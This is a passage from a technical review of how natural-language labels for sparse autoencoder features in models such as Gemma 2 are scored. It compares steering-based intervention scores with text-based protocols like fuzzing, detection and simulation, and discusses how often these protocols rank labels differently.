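The scoring step is fairly small, with 60 generated texts per feature and at most 480 new tokens. But the subject model must run again for every feature, and several more times during the binary search. Detection and fuzzing run it only once, to record the activations of all features over a fixed collection of text.

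### Trained features against two controls

Steering on random directions in a model's vector space also changes its output, and a language model can usually suggest an explanation for a list of tokens. Paulo and colleagues therefore use two controls.

The first is an untrained autoencoder with 131,072 random directions of equal length. Only the 50 most active features fire on each token, about as many as in the trained autoencoders. The autoencoder has to be sparse because the procedure needs prompts that end where a feature first fires. The binary search brings the random features to the same divergence as the trained ones, so both change the output by the same amount.

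The other control keeps the trained features but shuffles their labels, so the scorer reads the same steered texts, each with another feature's label. If the scores came only from general effects of steering, such as repetitive text that makes every label more likely, the shuffled labels would score as well as the real ones.

In layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B, trained features scored higher than random ones, and the gap grew with steering strength. Real labels also scored higher than shuffled ones. The random features are the more informative control on whether training matters. They changed the output as much as the trained features did, so their lower scores mean the changes were harder to describe in a few words, at least for this explainer.

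Average scores also rise with depth, starting from small values in the early layers. Paulo and colleagues attribute this to the later layers being closer to the output. Random features scored poorly even in late layers, so being close to the output doesn't make an arbitrary direction describable.

Arad and colleagues found a similar pattern with measures that use no labels. They took 100 random features from every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B and listed the 20 tokens that each feature's decoder direction promotes most, using the logit lens, which projects the direction straight onto the model's vocabulary. A feature's input score is the share of its most strongly activating tokens that are on this list. Its output score measures how much strong steering raises the probability of the best-ranked token on the list, after the neutral prompt "In my experience,".

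In the first half of the layers, features tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, the pattern reversed. In the layers between, both scores were low. Few features scored high on both. Layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B is about three quarters of the way through the model, a depth at which output features are relatively common.

Both studies could miss effects that start in early layers. The logit lens ignores everything that later layers do with a feature. Intervention scoring runs the later layers, but its labels and short texts cover only effects that appear within a few tokens. An early feature may therefore score low because its effect is indirect rather than absent.

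### Disagreement with fuzzing

In layer 32, features with higher fuzzing scores tended to have slightly lower intervention scores. Many features that would count as unexplained under fuzzing had effects that the explainer could describe. Paulo and colleagues present this as a main advantage of intervention scoring, since it finds explanations for features that would be discarded based on their text-based scores.

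In the early layers, fuzzing and intervention scores had little correlation because nearly all the intervention scores were small. They also had little correlation in layer 41, the last layer, but the reason is less clear. If intervention scores simply improved towards the output while fuzzing scores got worse, the negative correlation should be strongest there. So the result for layer 32 may not hold for features in general.

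A more basic problem with the comparison is that it changes the label and the score at the same time. For each feature, fuzzing tests a label that an explainer wrote from activating texts, while intervention scoring tests a label that a smaller explainer wrote from changes in next-token probabilities. A feature can do well on one score and badly on the other because the two labels differ in quality, even if both protocols would rank any given pair of labels in the same order.

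The negative correlation therefore suggests that some features are easier to describe by their triggers and others by their effects. It is much weaker evidence that the two protocols would score the same label differently. Testing that would require scoring both labels with both protocols. The label "reputation" would presumably fail at fuzzing, because the feature fires on words such as "its", and a good trigger label might fail at steering. Gur-Arieh and colleagues come closer to this test by scoring labels from both sources on the text that steering produces.

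### Short texts, small models and averages

The steered texts have at most eight new tokens, which is enough to show a preference for certain words but not a change in the structure of an argument or a tendency to contradict oneself later. The explainer would miss such effects even if the texts were longer, because it is given only changes to the next token. Intervention scoring in this form therefore suits features that promote a recognisable group of words. A feature with a slower effect could get a poor label and a low score, even if that effect is easy to describe.

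The intervention experiments use an explainer and a scorer with 8 billion parameters each, while the main detection and fuzzing experiments use a 70-billion-parameter model for both. Fuzzing scores fall when the smaller model does the scoring. Intervention scoring may be less sensitive to this, because a single group of promoted words is easy to recognise, but a low score could still come from a weak explainer or scorer. Intervention scoring also has no human benchmark, because Paulo and colleagues used only text-based protocols to score the labels that a person wrote for 100 features.

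Even with the divergence fixed, the experimenter still has to choose a steering strength. Strong steering separates trained features from random ones best, but it also moves the subject model furthest from normal operation and makes it most likely to repeat itself. Weak steering disturbs the model less, but the gains are smaller and harder to distinguish from noise. Features may also rank differently at different strengths.

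The average over prompts can also hide variation in a feature's effect across contexts. Gains of 1.75 nats on each of two prompts give the same score as gains of 3.5 and 0, though in the second case the label describes the effect on only one prompt. Such variation seems common. According to *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026), the same intervention can push a model's outputs in inconsistent directions across contexts and can disturb features unrelated to the intended effect. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) distinguishes features whose effects follow a reusable pattern from those whose effects are too diffuse to describe simply. For a diffuse feature, no short label would score well on all 30 prompts, and the spread of the gains would be more informative than their average.

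## Other tests of labels against steering, and whether text-based scores predict them

Several other tests change a feature inside the model and compare the result with the label, as intervention scoring does. They differ in what the judge sees and what it has to decide. The oldest predates labels for SAE features.

### Swapping a neuron's activation

In 2023, Huang, Geiger and colleagues audited neuron labels written by GPT-4. They checked the labels against texts and also treated each one as a causal claim. If a neuron represents a concept, changing the neuron should change what the model does with that concept.

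The causal test used interchange interventions, in which the researcher runs the model on two texts, copies the neuron's activation from the second run into the first, and checks whether the first run's output changes accordingly. In an invented example, a neuron is labelled "days of the week" and the texts are "Today is Monday, so tomorrow is" and "Today is Thursday, so tomorrow is". If the neuron encodes the day, the copied activation should move the model's answer from "Tuesday" towards "Friday". Unlike steering, this method gives the neuron only values it takes on real text.

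Even the most confident labels had high error rates on texts and little or no causal effect. The causal result partly reflects the use of neurons. A model may represent the day of the week across hundreds of them, so swapping one would do little even if its label correctly described what activates it. Autoencoders are supposed to gather a concept into one unit, so a causal test is fairer to their features.

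### Picking the steered text out of three

Gur-Arieh and colleagues turned the test into a multiple-choice question. They steer on the feature and collect the text the model writes, then do the same for two other features. A judge model reads the label and the three sets of texts and picks the set it thinks the label describes. Random guessing would be right one time in three.

This test avoids intervention scoring's sensitivity to exact wording, because two phrasings of the same idea should lead the judge to the same set. But vague labels can pass too easily. If the other two sets are about law and programming, the judge will pick the right set as reliably from "food" as from "leftovers".

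Gur-Arieh and colleagues also ran a form of generation scoring on the same labels, which removes the confound in the comparison of fuzzing with intervention scoring, where each test had its own label. Labels from activating texts often failed to capture the effects of steering. Labels from output evidence captured them better, whether the evidence was the tokens whose probability rises under steering (a method they call Token Change) or the tokens that the feature promotes under the logit lens. Combining activating texts with output evidence gave the best results on both tests.

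### How often the concept appears

Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, put a steering test next to three text-based ones and ran all four on the same labels. They call the steering test Faithfulness. The subject model continues random texts from a large collection while the experimenters set the feature to several multiples of the highest activation that they found in that collection. GPT-4o mini then judges whether each continuation expresses the labelled concept. With $R_k$ for the share that does so at multiple $k$, and $R_0$ for the share when the feature is switched off,

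$$\text{Faithfulness} = \frac{\max(\max_k R_k - R_0,\ 0)}{1 - R_0}$$

If 5% of continuations mention the concept with the feature off and 45% do at the best setting, the score is 0.40/0.95, or 0.42.

Faithfulness uses the best steering strength for each feature, whereas intervention scoring compares all features at the same divergence. Faithfulness therefore favors features that need strong steering, but it also favors degenerate text. Puri and colleagues acknowledge that they don't check whether the continuations are still grammatical, so a model that repeats "hair" twenty times could get a perfect score for the label "hair". The measure also misses features that suppress a concept, because it counts only increases.

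They scored 1,000 random features of a 16,000-feature autoencoder on layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, with labels from four sources.

| Source of the label | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.21 |
| Statistically distinctive words | 0.42 | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.21 |
| Tokens that the feature's direction promotes | 0.38 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.29 |
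| Strongest activating texts, with a tuned prompt | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.21 |

Clarity measures how well the feature's activation distinguishes random texts from texts that a model wrote using the label. Responsiveness does the same for natural texts that a model rated against the label, and Purity is the average precision on those rated texts. The labels built from promoted tokens score lowest on Clarity and Responsiveness but highest on Faithfulness. In another comparison in the paper, the Neuronpedia labels and the tuned ones both scored 0.17 on Faithfulness, with the other three scores unchanged. A gap of 0.04 may therefore be noise, but the gap in the table is twice as large.

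Changes that raised labels' text-based scores had little effect on Faithfulness. Giving the explainer 20 worked examples instead of none raised Clarity from 0.53 to 0.61 and Purity from 0.70 to 0.73, while Faithfulness went from 0.17 to 0.16. Replacing Llama 3.1 8B with GPT-4o as the explainer raised Clarity from 0.50 to 0.61 and left Faithfulness at 0.17. One reason may be that a better description of a feature's triggers can't raise Faithfulness if steering on the feature doesn't produce text about them.

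Neuron labels scored about 0.01, compared with 0.17 for the autoencoder's labels, which fits the failure of neuron labels in the earlier causal test. The low neuron score also shows that taking the maximum over several steering strengths adds little by itself, although it could turn a few false matches into a positive score.

Boggust and colleagues used Faithfulness to compare ordinary labels with semantic regexes, a structured notation in which "[:field color:]", for example, stands for any colour word. They scored 100 features per layer in autoencoders for GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B. The regexes beat one of the two kinds of ordinary label on Clarity in all three autoencoders, and on detection, fuzzing and Responsiveness in two of them. They list no significant differences in Faithfulness. The format of the label, like the prompt and the explainer, seems to affect text-based scores more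 than steering scores.

### Promoted and suppressed tokens

*From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) scores a label on the token changes rather than on generated text. Its agent, DAFI, writes separate descriptions of what activates a feature, what the feature promotes, and how the two are connected. It tests all three and revises those that fail, for up to ten rounds.

To test the output description, they amplify the feature in a context where it already fires and record the change $\Delta(v)$ in the logit of each token $v$ (its raw score before conversion to a probability). They keep up to 30 tokens with the largest increases, $T^+$, and up to 30 with the largest decreases, $T^-$. A judge model marks each token with $a_v = 1$ if the description covers it and 0 otherwise. The Output score is

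$$S_{\text{out}} = \frac{\sum_{v \in T^+} a_v\,\Delta(v)\; -\; \sum_{v \in T^-} a_v\,|\Delta(v)|}{\sum_{v \in T^+} \Delta(v)}$$

The passing score for a description is 0.5. The subtraction fixes a problem in the first version, where the judge saw only the ten most promoted tokens and a broad description could cover them all.

Suppose a feature fires on words about cats. The changes below are invented.

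| Token | Change in logit | "affectionate words" | "adjectives for animals" | "English words" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cute | +3.0 | covered | covered | covered |
| lovely | +2.0 | covered | covered | covered |
| purr | +1.0 | – | – | covered |
| fierce | -1.5 | – | covered | covered |
| **Output score** | | 0.83 | 0.58 | 0.75 |

The best description scores highest, and the penalty lowers the score of "adjectives for animals" by a quarter of a point because that description includes "fierce". But "English words" has the second-highest score and passes easily. A description that covers everything scores 1 minus the ratio of suppressed to promoted change, so it fails only when the suppressed change is more than half the promoted change.

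On 100 features from five layers of Gemma 2 2B, DAFI's descriptions had an average Output score of 0.667, compared with 0.278 for Token Change descriptions. The gap was widest in layer 0, where Token Change scored 0.108, and narrowest in layer 24, where it scored 0.461. DAFI used about 758,000 model tokens per feature for its three descriptions, and Token Change used about 4,800 for its single description.

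The comparison gives DAFI an advantage, because its agent sees its scores and Token Change has no access to them. Across all 250 features, DAFI's average score rose from 0.325 before revision to 0.695 after it. One way the agent can respond to a low Output score is to replace the prompts it steers on, so a higher score can come from a better description or from an easier test. GPT-5.6 Sol judged the final descriptions again and agreed with the original judge on 87.1% of pass decisions. This suggests that the judging is sound, but it doesn't show whether the descriptions improved or the tests got easier, because GPT-5.6 Sol saw the same evidence.

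### When the triggers and the effects differ

Of the 250 features, 215 had passing descriptions of both their triggers and their effects. Liu and colleagues sorted these pairs of descriptions into three groups to see how often a feature's effects mean the same as its triggers.

| Relation | Share | Example: triggers | Example: promoted tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent: the same core concept | 29.3% | construction materials | mortar, limestone, blocks |
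| Shift: different concepts with a supported link | 63.7% | tourism | Malibu, Kauai, Puglia |
| Break: no established link | 7.0% | "progress" and related forms | whilst, enquiry |

Shift and Break together make up the 70.7% that the paper reports as not equivalent. A language model assigned the groups, and the authors reviewed them. The model read both descriptions, the description of the link, and a judge's score and reasoning for the link. It was instructed to choose Break if the evidence supported no coherent connection, otherwise Equivalent if the core meaning survived, and Shift in all remaining cases. A broad topical association was not enough for Equivalent.

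Shift is thus the default for any pair that is related but not identical, and it is hard to distinguish from Equivalent. Two human raters agreed on the relation for only 70% of a sample of features. In several Shift features, the triggers and the promoted tokens are closely related. One fires on game mechanics and promotes "balance", "balancing" and "nerf". Another fires on legal citations and promotes "Code", "amended" and "statutes". Someone who knew only the label for the second feature's triggers would correctly expect steering on it to produce legal text.

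The 70.7% is therefore not the share of features whose text-based label misleads about steering. Only 7%, or about 15 features, had effects with no established connection to their triggers. That figure may be low, because DAFI looks for a link and revises its descriptions until a judge accepts one, which probably moves some features from Break to Shift. For most features, a label for the triggers seems to predict the general area of the effect, such as tourism, but not the specific words the model will say, such as "Puglia".

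### Which single features steer as labelled

AxBench, a benchmark that Wu, Arora and colleagues released in 2025, tests whether someone can search the labels for a concept, steer on the matching feature and get text about that concept. It takes Neuronpedia's labels, which were written from activating texts, and steers on each feature while the model follows ordinary instructions. A judge model gives each answer three ratings of 0, 1 or 2, for whether it contains the concept, whether it follows the instruction and whether it is fluent. The answer's score is the harmonic mean of these ratings.

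A single rating of 0 makes the whole score 0, so repetitive text scores 0 even if it is full of the concept. Three nonzero ratings give a score of at least 1, so the published averages for SAE features in Gemma 2 9B, 0.191 at layer 20 and 0.140 at layer 31, mean that at least 80% of the answers scored 0. Prompting the model to include the concept scored about 1.07 at both layers.

Arad and colleagues argued that most of these features were the wrong ones to steer on. Their remedy is the output score, which shares its name with DAFI's measure but needs no label. It follows the best-ranked of the feature's 20 logit-lens tokens under strong steering. With $r$ for that token's rank, $p$ for its probability and $|V|$ for the size of the vocabulary, they compute

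$$P = \Big(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\Big)\,p, \qquad S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{steered}} - P_{\text{unsteered}}$$

The output score is near 1 if steering makes one of the 20 tokens almost certain, and near 0 if it promotes other tokens or no particular token.

In the paper's own test, the model continued 50 short prompts by up to 20 tokens under steering. Without a filter, a continuation contained on average 0.5 to 0.6 tokens from the feature's list of 20. For features with an output score above 0.9, the average was 1.1 to 1.4. Dropping features at random made no difference. The test is partly circular, because the filter and the measure of success use the same 20 tokens.

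AxBench gives a more independent check, because its judge checks for the concept that the text-based label describes. Arad and colleagues reran it on 1,000 concept-feature pairs.

| Features of Gemma 2 9B | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Published score, all features | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Rerun, all features | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Rerun, output score of at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| Rerun, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

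They describe the improvement as nearly threefold, which is true relative to the published scores. Relative to their own rerun without the filter, scores improved by a factor of 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31. The unfiltered rerun scored higher than the published results, possibly because it used different instructions or because the judge is unstable.

A label written from texts predicts steering much better for some features than for others, and one forward pass helps identify which. Features with high input and output scores are a partial exception. They tend to produce words that accompany the expected word rather than the word itself, as when the "contact" feature made the model write about "lenses". These features resemble the Shift features in DAFI's sample.

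The output-score filter didn't carry over to a smaller model when Liu and colleagues tried it on 500 AxBench concepts in Gemma 2 2B. They compared filters by the area under the curve of average steering score against the share of features kept. A filter in which a language model read DAFI's descriptions and scores beat keeping every feature by 23.2% and beat the output-score filter by 30.5%, which implies that the output-score filter did about 6% worse than no filter. The two studies also differ in the judge, the instructions and the rule for choosing the steering strength, so Liu and colleagues present their result as a failure to transfer, not a refutation. Still, a threshold from one model may be useless on another.

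### Whole autoencoders

*Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* tests a different claim, that autoencoders whose features have better labels are also better for steering. It compares 90 autoencoders with 16,000 features each, trained on Gemma 2 2B, Qwen 2.5 3B and Gemma 2 9B in five designs and at six levels of sparsity. Each autoencoder's interpretability score is its average over 1,000 features on the SAEBench version of detection, and its steering score is based on AxBench ratings for 100 of those features.

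Kendall's rank coefficient measures how well the two rankings agree. It is the share of autoencoder pairs that the two scores put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite order. Over all 90 autoencoders it was 0.298, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.42. Ignoring ties, the autoencoder with the better labels also steered better in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance.

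The link depended on sparsity. Among the 15 autoencoders with about 50 active features per token, the coefficient was 0.54. It fell to 0.18 at 160 active features and was slightly negative at 520 and 820, though neither of those values was distinguishable from zero. The coefficient also varied by autoencoder design, from 0.42 for JumpReLU to -0.20 for Gated.

A positive correlation between autoencoders says nothing certain about the features inside one. Here are two invented autoencoders with two features each.

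| | Detection score | Steering score |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder 1, feature a | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Autoencoder 1, feature b | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Autoencoder 2, feature a | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Autoencoder 2, feature b | 0.6 | 0.3 |

Autoencoder 1 has the higher average on both scores, so across autoencoders better labels go with better steering. Within each autoencoder, however, the feature with the better label steers worse. The weak positive result for whole autoencoders is therefore compatible with the slightly negative correlation between fuzzing and intervention scores in layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B. Someone choosing an autoencoder can give a little weight to its average detection score, but that doesn't justify choosing a feature by its own score.

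The study also selects features by a measure called Δ Token Confidence, which is the change in the average log probability of the model's top few next tokens when the feature is amplified. It keeps the features with the largest changes in either direction. Although the measure uses neither the label nor the identity of the tokens, selecting features this way raised the steering score on Gemma 2 2B from 0.133 for all features to 0.328, compared with 0.233 using the filter of Arad and colleagues. On Gemma 2 9B, the score rose from 0.142 to 0.289, compared with 0.255 using that filter.

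These gains are probably overstated. The procedure tries several subsets of features and keeps the one that steers best, so the choice of features partly depends on the result being measured. The paper also gives its average advantage over the older filter as 52.52%, but its table of scores implies 41%, 37% and 13% for the three models. The older filter helps on Gemma 2 2B in this paper but not in the test by Liu and colleagues, who used a different layer and other autoencoders.

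The paper reports that the correlation between interpretability and utility vanishes after selection, with a coefficient of -0.07 and an interval that includes zero. But the coefficient is calculated from the percentage gain from selection, and an autoencoder that starts low can gain a lot and still end up worse. For example, one that goes from 0.10 to 0.25 gains 150%, while one that goes from 0.20 to 0.35 gains 75%. The result shows that interpretability doesn't predict how much selection helps. It doesn't show whether autoencoders with better labels still steer better once the weak features are removed.

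### Labels from tagged posts

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, changed the labels instead of filtering features by their effects alone. They used no explainer and took their labels from the tags that users of the Stack Exchange question-and-answer sites give their own posts, such as "baseball". They then looked for the feature that best matches each tag.

For every post, they compute the share of tokens on which the feature fires, and they count the post as a positive if that share exceeds a threshold. They then compare the positives with the tag using a calibrated F1 score. With $t$ for the share of tagged posts that the feature picks out and $f$ for the share of untagged posts that it picks out, the score is

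$$F_1^c = \frac{2t}{1 + t + \frac{1-\pi_0}{\pi_0}\,f}$$

where $\pi_0$ is an assumed frequency for the tag, the same for all tags so that their scores are comparable. They set it to 0.001, which multiplies $f$ by 999. A feature that picks out every tagged post and 0.1% of the others scores 0.67, and at 1% of the others it scores 0.17. Balanced accuracy would be above 0.99 in both cases. The score is still text-based, but it punishes broad matches in the way that detection with random negatives cannot.

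They discarded tags with fewer than 50 posts and features with an output score below 0.001, then kept the 50 best feature-tag pairs. They tested these pairs on AxBench with features from layers 17 and 32 of Gemma 2 9B. They chose a steering strength for each pair by cross-validation, so no strength was chosen using the answers it was scored on. They had tuned the method only on layer 32 and seven of the eleven sites.

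At several sites, steering came close to AxBench's published score for LoRA, which is light fine-tuning on examples of the concept, but it still fell short of prompting. Part of the improvement comes from simpler labels, since prompting also did better with the tags than with Neuronpedia's descriptions. But simpler labels can't explain all of it, because prompting was far better than steering at getting the concept into the answer with Neuronpedia's labels, and the tags mostly closed that gap.

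Removing the output score, which leaves the method relying entirely on how features respond to texts, reduced steering performance only modestly. This is the best evidence so far that a text-based match can predict steering, if the matching is strict about false positives. But the test covers only the best 50 matches from autoencoders with 131,000 features, all on topics that people tag often. A feature such as the one for reputation, which fires before the words it promotes, would probably match no tag and be left out of the test.

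The choice of features matters here as much as their labels. When Jørgensen and Hansen put Neuronpedia's original labels back on the features their method had chosen, those features still steered better than randomly chosen ones.

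## How often the protocols rank explanations differently

A disagreement between two scoring protocols matters when they rank the same two labels in opposite order. The best data on how often this happens come from Paulo and colleagues, who scored 800 labels with all five text-based protocols. The labels describe features from four layers of the 131,000-feature autoencoder for Gemma 2 9B. They tested each label with every protocol on 100 activating and 100 non-activating contexts. The comparison leaves out intervention scoring because it was used on different labels. In layer 32, intervention scores had a slight negative correlation with fuzzing scores.

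### From correlations to reversed pairs

Paulo and colleagues report Spearman correlations, which don't directly show how often two scores reverse a pair of labels. Kendall's coefficient, which *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* uses to compare whole autoencoders, would give that share exactly if there are no ties, as half of one minus the coefficient. A Spearman correlation $\rho$ gives it only approximately, on the assumption that the two scores are jointly normal:

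$$r = 2\sin\left(\frac{\pi\rho}{6}\right), \qquad \text{share reversed} = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{\arcsin(r)}{\pi}$$

Here $r$ is the Pearson correlation that a normal distribution with this $\rho$ would have. The table gives $\rho$ for each pair of scores, followed by the estimated share of label pairs that the two scores rank in opposite order.

| | Detection | Simulation | Embedding | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
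| Fuzzing | 0.73 (23%) | 0.75 (22%) | 0.41 (36%) | 0.30 (40%) |
| Detection | | 0.44 (35%) | 0.71 (24%) | 0.62 (28%) |
| Simulation | | | 0.28 (41%) | 0.15 (45%) |
| Embedding | | | | 0.79 (20%) |

Two unrelated scores would rank half of all pairs in opposite orders. Real scores are bounded and often skewed, so they are not exactly normal. The approximation still looks tolerable, because all ten Pearson correlations that Paulo and colleagues also report are within 0.03 of the $r$ that the formula predicts.

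Fuzzing and simulation agree well because both test whether a label picks out the right tokens. Embedding and surprisal agree well with each other but poorly with simulation, since they mostly measure whether the label fits the text as a whole. Detection lies in between, with correlations of 0.73 with fuzzing and 0.71 with embedding. Detection and fuzzing may agree partly because they use the same Llama scorer and nearly the same prompt. A bias in that scorer, such as accepting long labels too easily, would raise both scores.

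Most reversals involve labels that are close in quality. If two labels are two standard deviations apart on fuzzing, or about 0.28 (for example, 0.62 and 0.90), detection would rank them in the opposite order only 6% of the time under the same normal approximation. Simulation and embedding agree so weakly that a gap of two standard deviations on one score still leaves a 33% chance of reversal on the other.

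Part of the disagreement with simulation comes from the simulator. When Paulo and colleagues replaced Llama with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the simulator on a subset of 100 labels, simulation's correlation with detection rose from 0.31 to 0.38, and its correlation with fuzzing rose from 0.69 to 0.75. They expect the same would happen on the full set. However, the higher correlation with detection would lower the share of pairs that simulation and detection rank in opposite orders only from about 40% to 37%.

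The figures also depend on how the test is built. Paulo and Belrose found a similar correlation between fuzzing and detection, 0.71, on 56 features of a much smaller model. But in EleutherAI's 2024 version, the two scores did not correlate for labels written from random samples of a feature's activations. That version put the wrong marks in activating texts, where the scorer often failed to notice them, so its fuzzing scores probably contained little information about the labels.

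### Four features on which the scores clash

Paulo and colleagues describe four labels that scored high on one protocol and low on another. They chose these labels to illustrate disagreement, so the gaps between the scores are larger than usual.

| What the label describes | High score | Low score |
|---|---|---|
| Verbs that link a subject to more information (layer 8) | Fuzzing 0.90 | Detection 0.43 |
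| URLs with query parameters (layer 8) | Fuzzing 0.97 | Simulation 0.19 |
| Logical operators and conjunctions (layer 24) | Simulation 0.73 | Embedding 0.43 |
| Words for direction, movement or progression (layer 16) | Embedding 0.74 | Simulation 0.04 |

The linking-verb feature fires on "is" in texts such as "this is technically correct syntax". When "is" was marked, the scorer correctly accepted it as a linking verb. Without the marks, it rejected these texts and accepted others on which the feature does not fire, including one about a neuroscientist describing a piece of research. Most English texts of 32 tokens contain a linking verb, so the label does little to help the scorer identify the activating ones. The label is too broad, like label A in the constructed example, which names "stop" but leaves out the negation. Both activating texts that Paulo and colleagues quote have "this" just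 before the verb, which may be the missing condition, though two texts are weak evidence.

With the URL feature, the fuzzing scorer only had to recognise links, but the simulator had to predict which parts of the link activate the feature, and the label doesn't specify them. A small calculation shows how much this can cost. Suppose a link takes up 12 of the 32 tokens in a text, the feature fires equally strongly on two of them, and the simulator predicts the same activation for all 12. The correlation is then

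$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 20}{12 \times 30}} = 0.33$$

even though the simulator has found the link and left the other 20 tokens alone. The low simulation score is therefore a fair complaint about precision within the link. Whether it matters depends on whether someone needs to know the exact token.

The feature for conjunctions fires on "plus". The simulator correctly predicted that it would fire there and nowhere else in texts about construction costs, home-made bread and a comic-book artist. These texts share no subject with each other or with logical operators, which the label describes, so the encoder placed them far from the label. The low score is mostly due to the protocol. The label is also somewhat too broad, because it mentions contrast and comparison, which would cover words such as "but".

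For the feature about movement, most of the activating texts mention motion, and the encoder detected this. But the label gives almost no useful information about which token activates the feature, only about the kind of text. It lists verbs, prepositions and adverbs, which leaves a simulator with far too many candidates. In one text, the simulator predicted activations on "waited" and on a later "to", and missed the real activation in "to close down". The simulation score was 0.04, close to that of a random label.

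Paulo and colleagues recommend scoring labels with more than one protocol for this reason. A single low score doesn't show whether the label or the protocol caused it, but comparing scores from several protocols often does. A high fuzzing score with a low detection score suggests that the label leaves out a necessary context, as in the "is" example. A high embedding score with a low simulation score suggests that the label gives only the topic.

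### Ranking features and ranking rival labels

The correlations compare labels for different features, so they are relevant to finding the best-explained features in an autoencoder. Choosing the best of three candidate labels for one feature requires a different figure, which the table doesn't provide.

Protocols could disagree more or less often about rival labels for the same feature than about labels for different features. Much of the spread in scores comes from the features themselves. A feature that fires on a single rare word is easy to label and score, so it does well on every protocol, which raises the correlation between protocols. Rival labels for the same feature share that advantage, so their scores are closer together and protocols are more likely to order them differently. But some disagreement comes from a protocol's bias against a type of feature. Embedding scoring would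 underrate nearly every label for "plus", including the good ones, and a bias that lowers all the rivals equally doesn't change their order.

The "stop" labels show how a reversal happens within one feature. The table adds label D to labels A to C. Label D describes the feature as firing on "don't" or "won't" when "stop" comes next. The simulation scores are based on the assumptions that each word of the eight contexts is a token, the feature has an activation of 1 when it fires, and the simulator predicts 1 exactly where the label applies.

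| Label | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Detection, if no silent text contains "stop" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: the word "stop" | 0.80 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| B: "stop" after "don't" | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| C: "stop" after "don't" or "won't" | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| D: "don't" or "won't" before "stop" | -0.09 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

Detection and fuzzing order two of the six pairs of labels in opposite ways. Detection ranks D above A and B, while fuzzing ranks it below both. Both protocols rank C above B. In each of the other three pairs, one protocol gives the two labels the same score. Averaging the detection and fuzzing scores would put C first with 1.0, followed by A with 0.88, and B and D with 0.75 each.

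The last column shows the limit of combining scores. If no silent text contains "stop", detection, fuzzing and simulation all wrongly give label A a perfect score. Protocols that share the same test texts miss the same cases, so their agreement is weak evidence for a label.

Paulo and colleagues compare rival labels for two real features, one about buffers and one about food. In each case, one label came from the strongest activations and the other from the whole range, and fuzzing and detection preferred the same label. The score gaps were large, between 0.15 and 0.35. These cases illustrate how sampling can help or hurt a label, so we can't use them to estimate how often the protocols disagree. That would require scoring several labels for each of a few hundred features with every protocol.

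### Which source of labels wins

Researchers also use scores to choose between methods of writing labels, and here too the highest-scoring method depends on the protocol. Paulo and colleagues compared four explainers by their median scores.

| Explainer | Fuzzing | Detection | Embedding | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | **0.76** | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.75 | **0.75** | 0.70 | 0.30 |
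| Human | 0.75 | 0.74 | **0.71** | **0.36** |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.26 |

Llama 70B's labels have the highest median score on fuzzing, Claude's on detection and the human's on the other two, but most of these leads are small enough to be noise. The middle half of the fuzzing scores for Llama 70B's labels runs from 0.67 to 0.86. With that spread, the median has a standard error of roughly 0.01 over about 500 features, and about 0.02 over the 100 features that the human labelled, so a lead of 0.01 could easily be chance. Comparing the explainers feature by feature could detect smaller differences, but the medians alone don't allow that.

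The protocols agree that Llama 8B is the weakest explainer. It is last on all four scores, by 0.03 to 0.05, and this difference is probably real. The human's lead of 0.06 on simulation may also be real, but the spread makes it hard to judge. Paulo and colleagues describe the ranges in their table as the middle half of the scores. The human's range for simulation is 0.32 to 0.39, which is oddly narrow for a measure on which individual labels scored 0.04, 0.19 and 0.73. If the ranges instead describe uncertainty about the median, the evidence for the lead is weaker.

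The conflict is clearer for example sampling. Labels written from the strongest activations did worst on fuzzing and best on embedding. In both cases the gap between the best and worst sampling methods was 0.04, about three times the standard error of a difference. So the protocols can rank methods differently, as well as single labels. Testing more features wouldn't resolve this, because it requires a decision about whether a label should cover the weak activations.

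Chanin found the same pattern when comparing whole autoencoders on the metrics in the SAEBench benchmark. When the autoencoders had very different designs, the metrics ranked them similarly, with an average Spearman correlation of 0.44. Among variants of a single design, the average was 0.08. Two versions of one probing metric, one testing how well a single feature identifies a concept and the other testing ten features, had a correlation of -0.4. Most of these metrics don't score labels, but label scores can likewise agree about large differences and give unrelated rankings when the differences are small.

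### How well each protocol agrees with itself

A protocol can also disagree with itself when someone repeats it under slightly different conditions. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, a preprint from July 2026, measured this for simulation, detection, fuzzing and the Purity score of Puri and colleagues. It covers two subject models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, with about 250 features targeted in each experiment. Gemini Flash scored all the labels. The researchers changed one thing at a time:

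- **Corpus.** They wrote and scored labels separately on mixed text from the Pile, web text from C4, Wikipedia articles and GitHub code.
- **Draw.** They drew ten texts at random from a feature's 100 strongest, and did this five times, with a new label each time.
- **Explainer.** Gemini Flash or GPT-4o mini wrote the label.
- **Wording.** They scored each label and three paraphrases of it on the same texts.

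Their main measure is the intraclass correlation,

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

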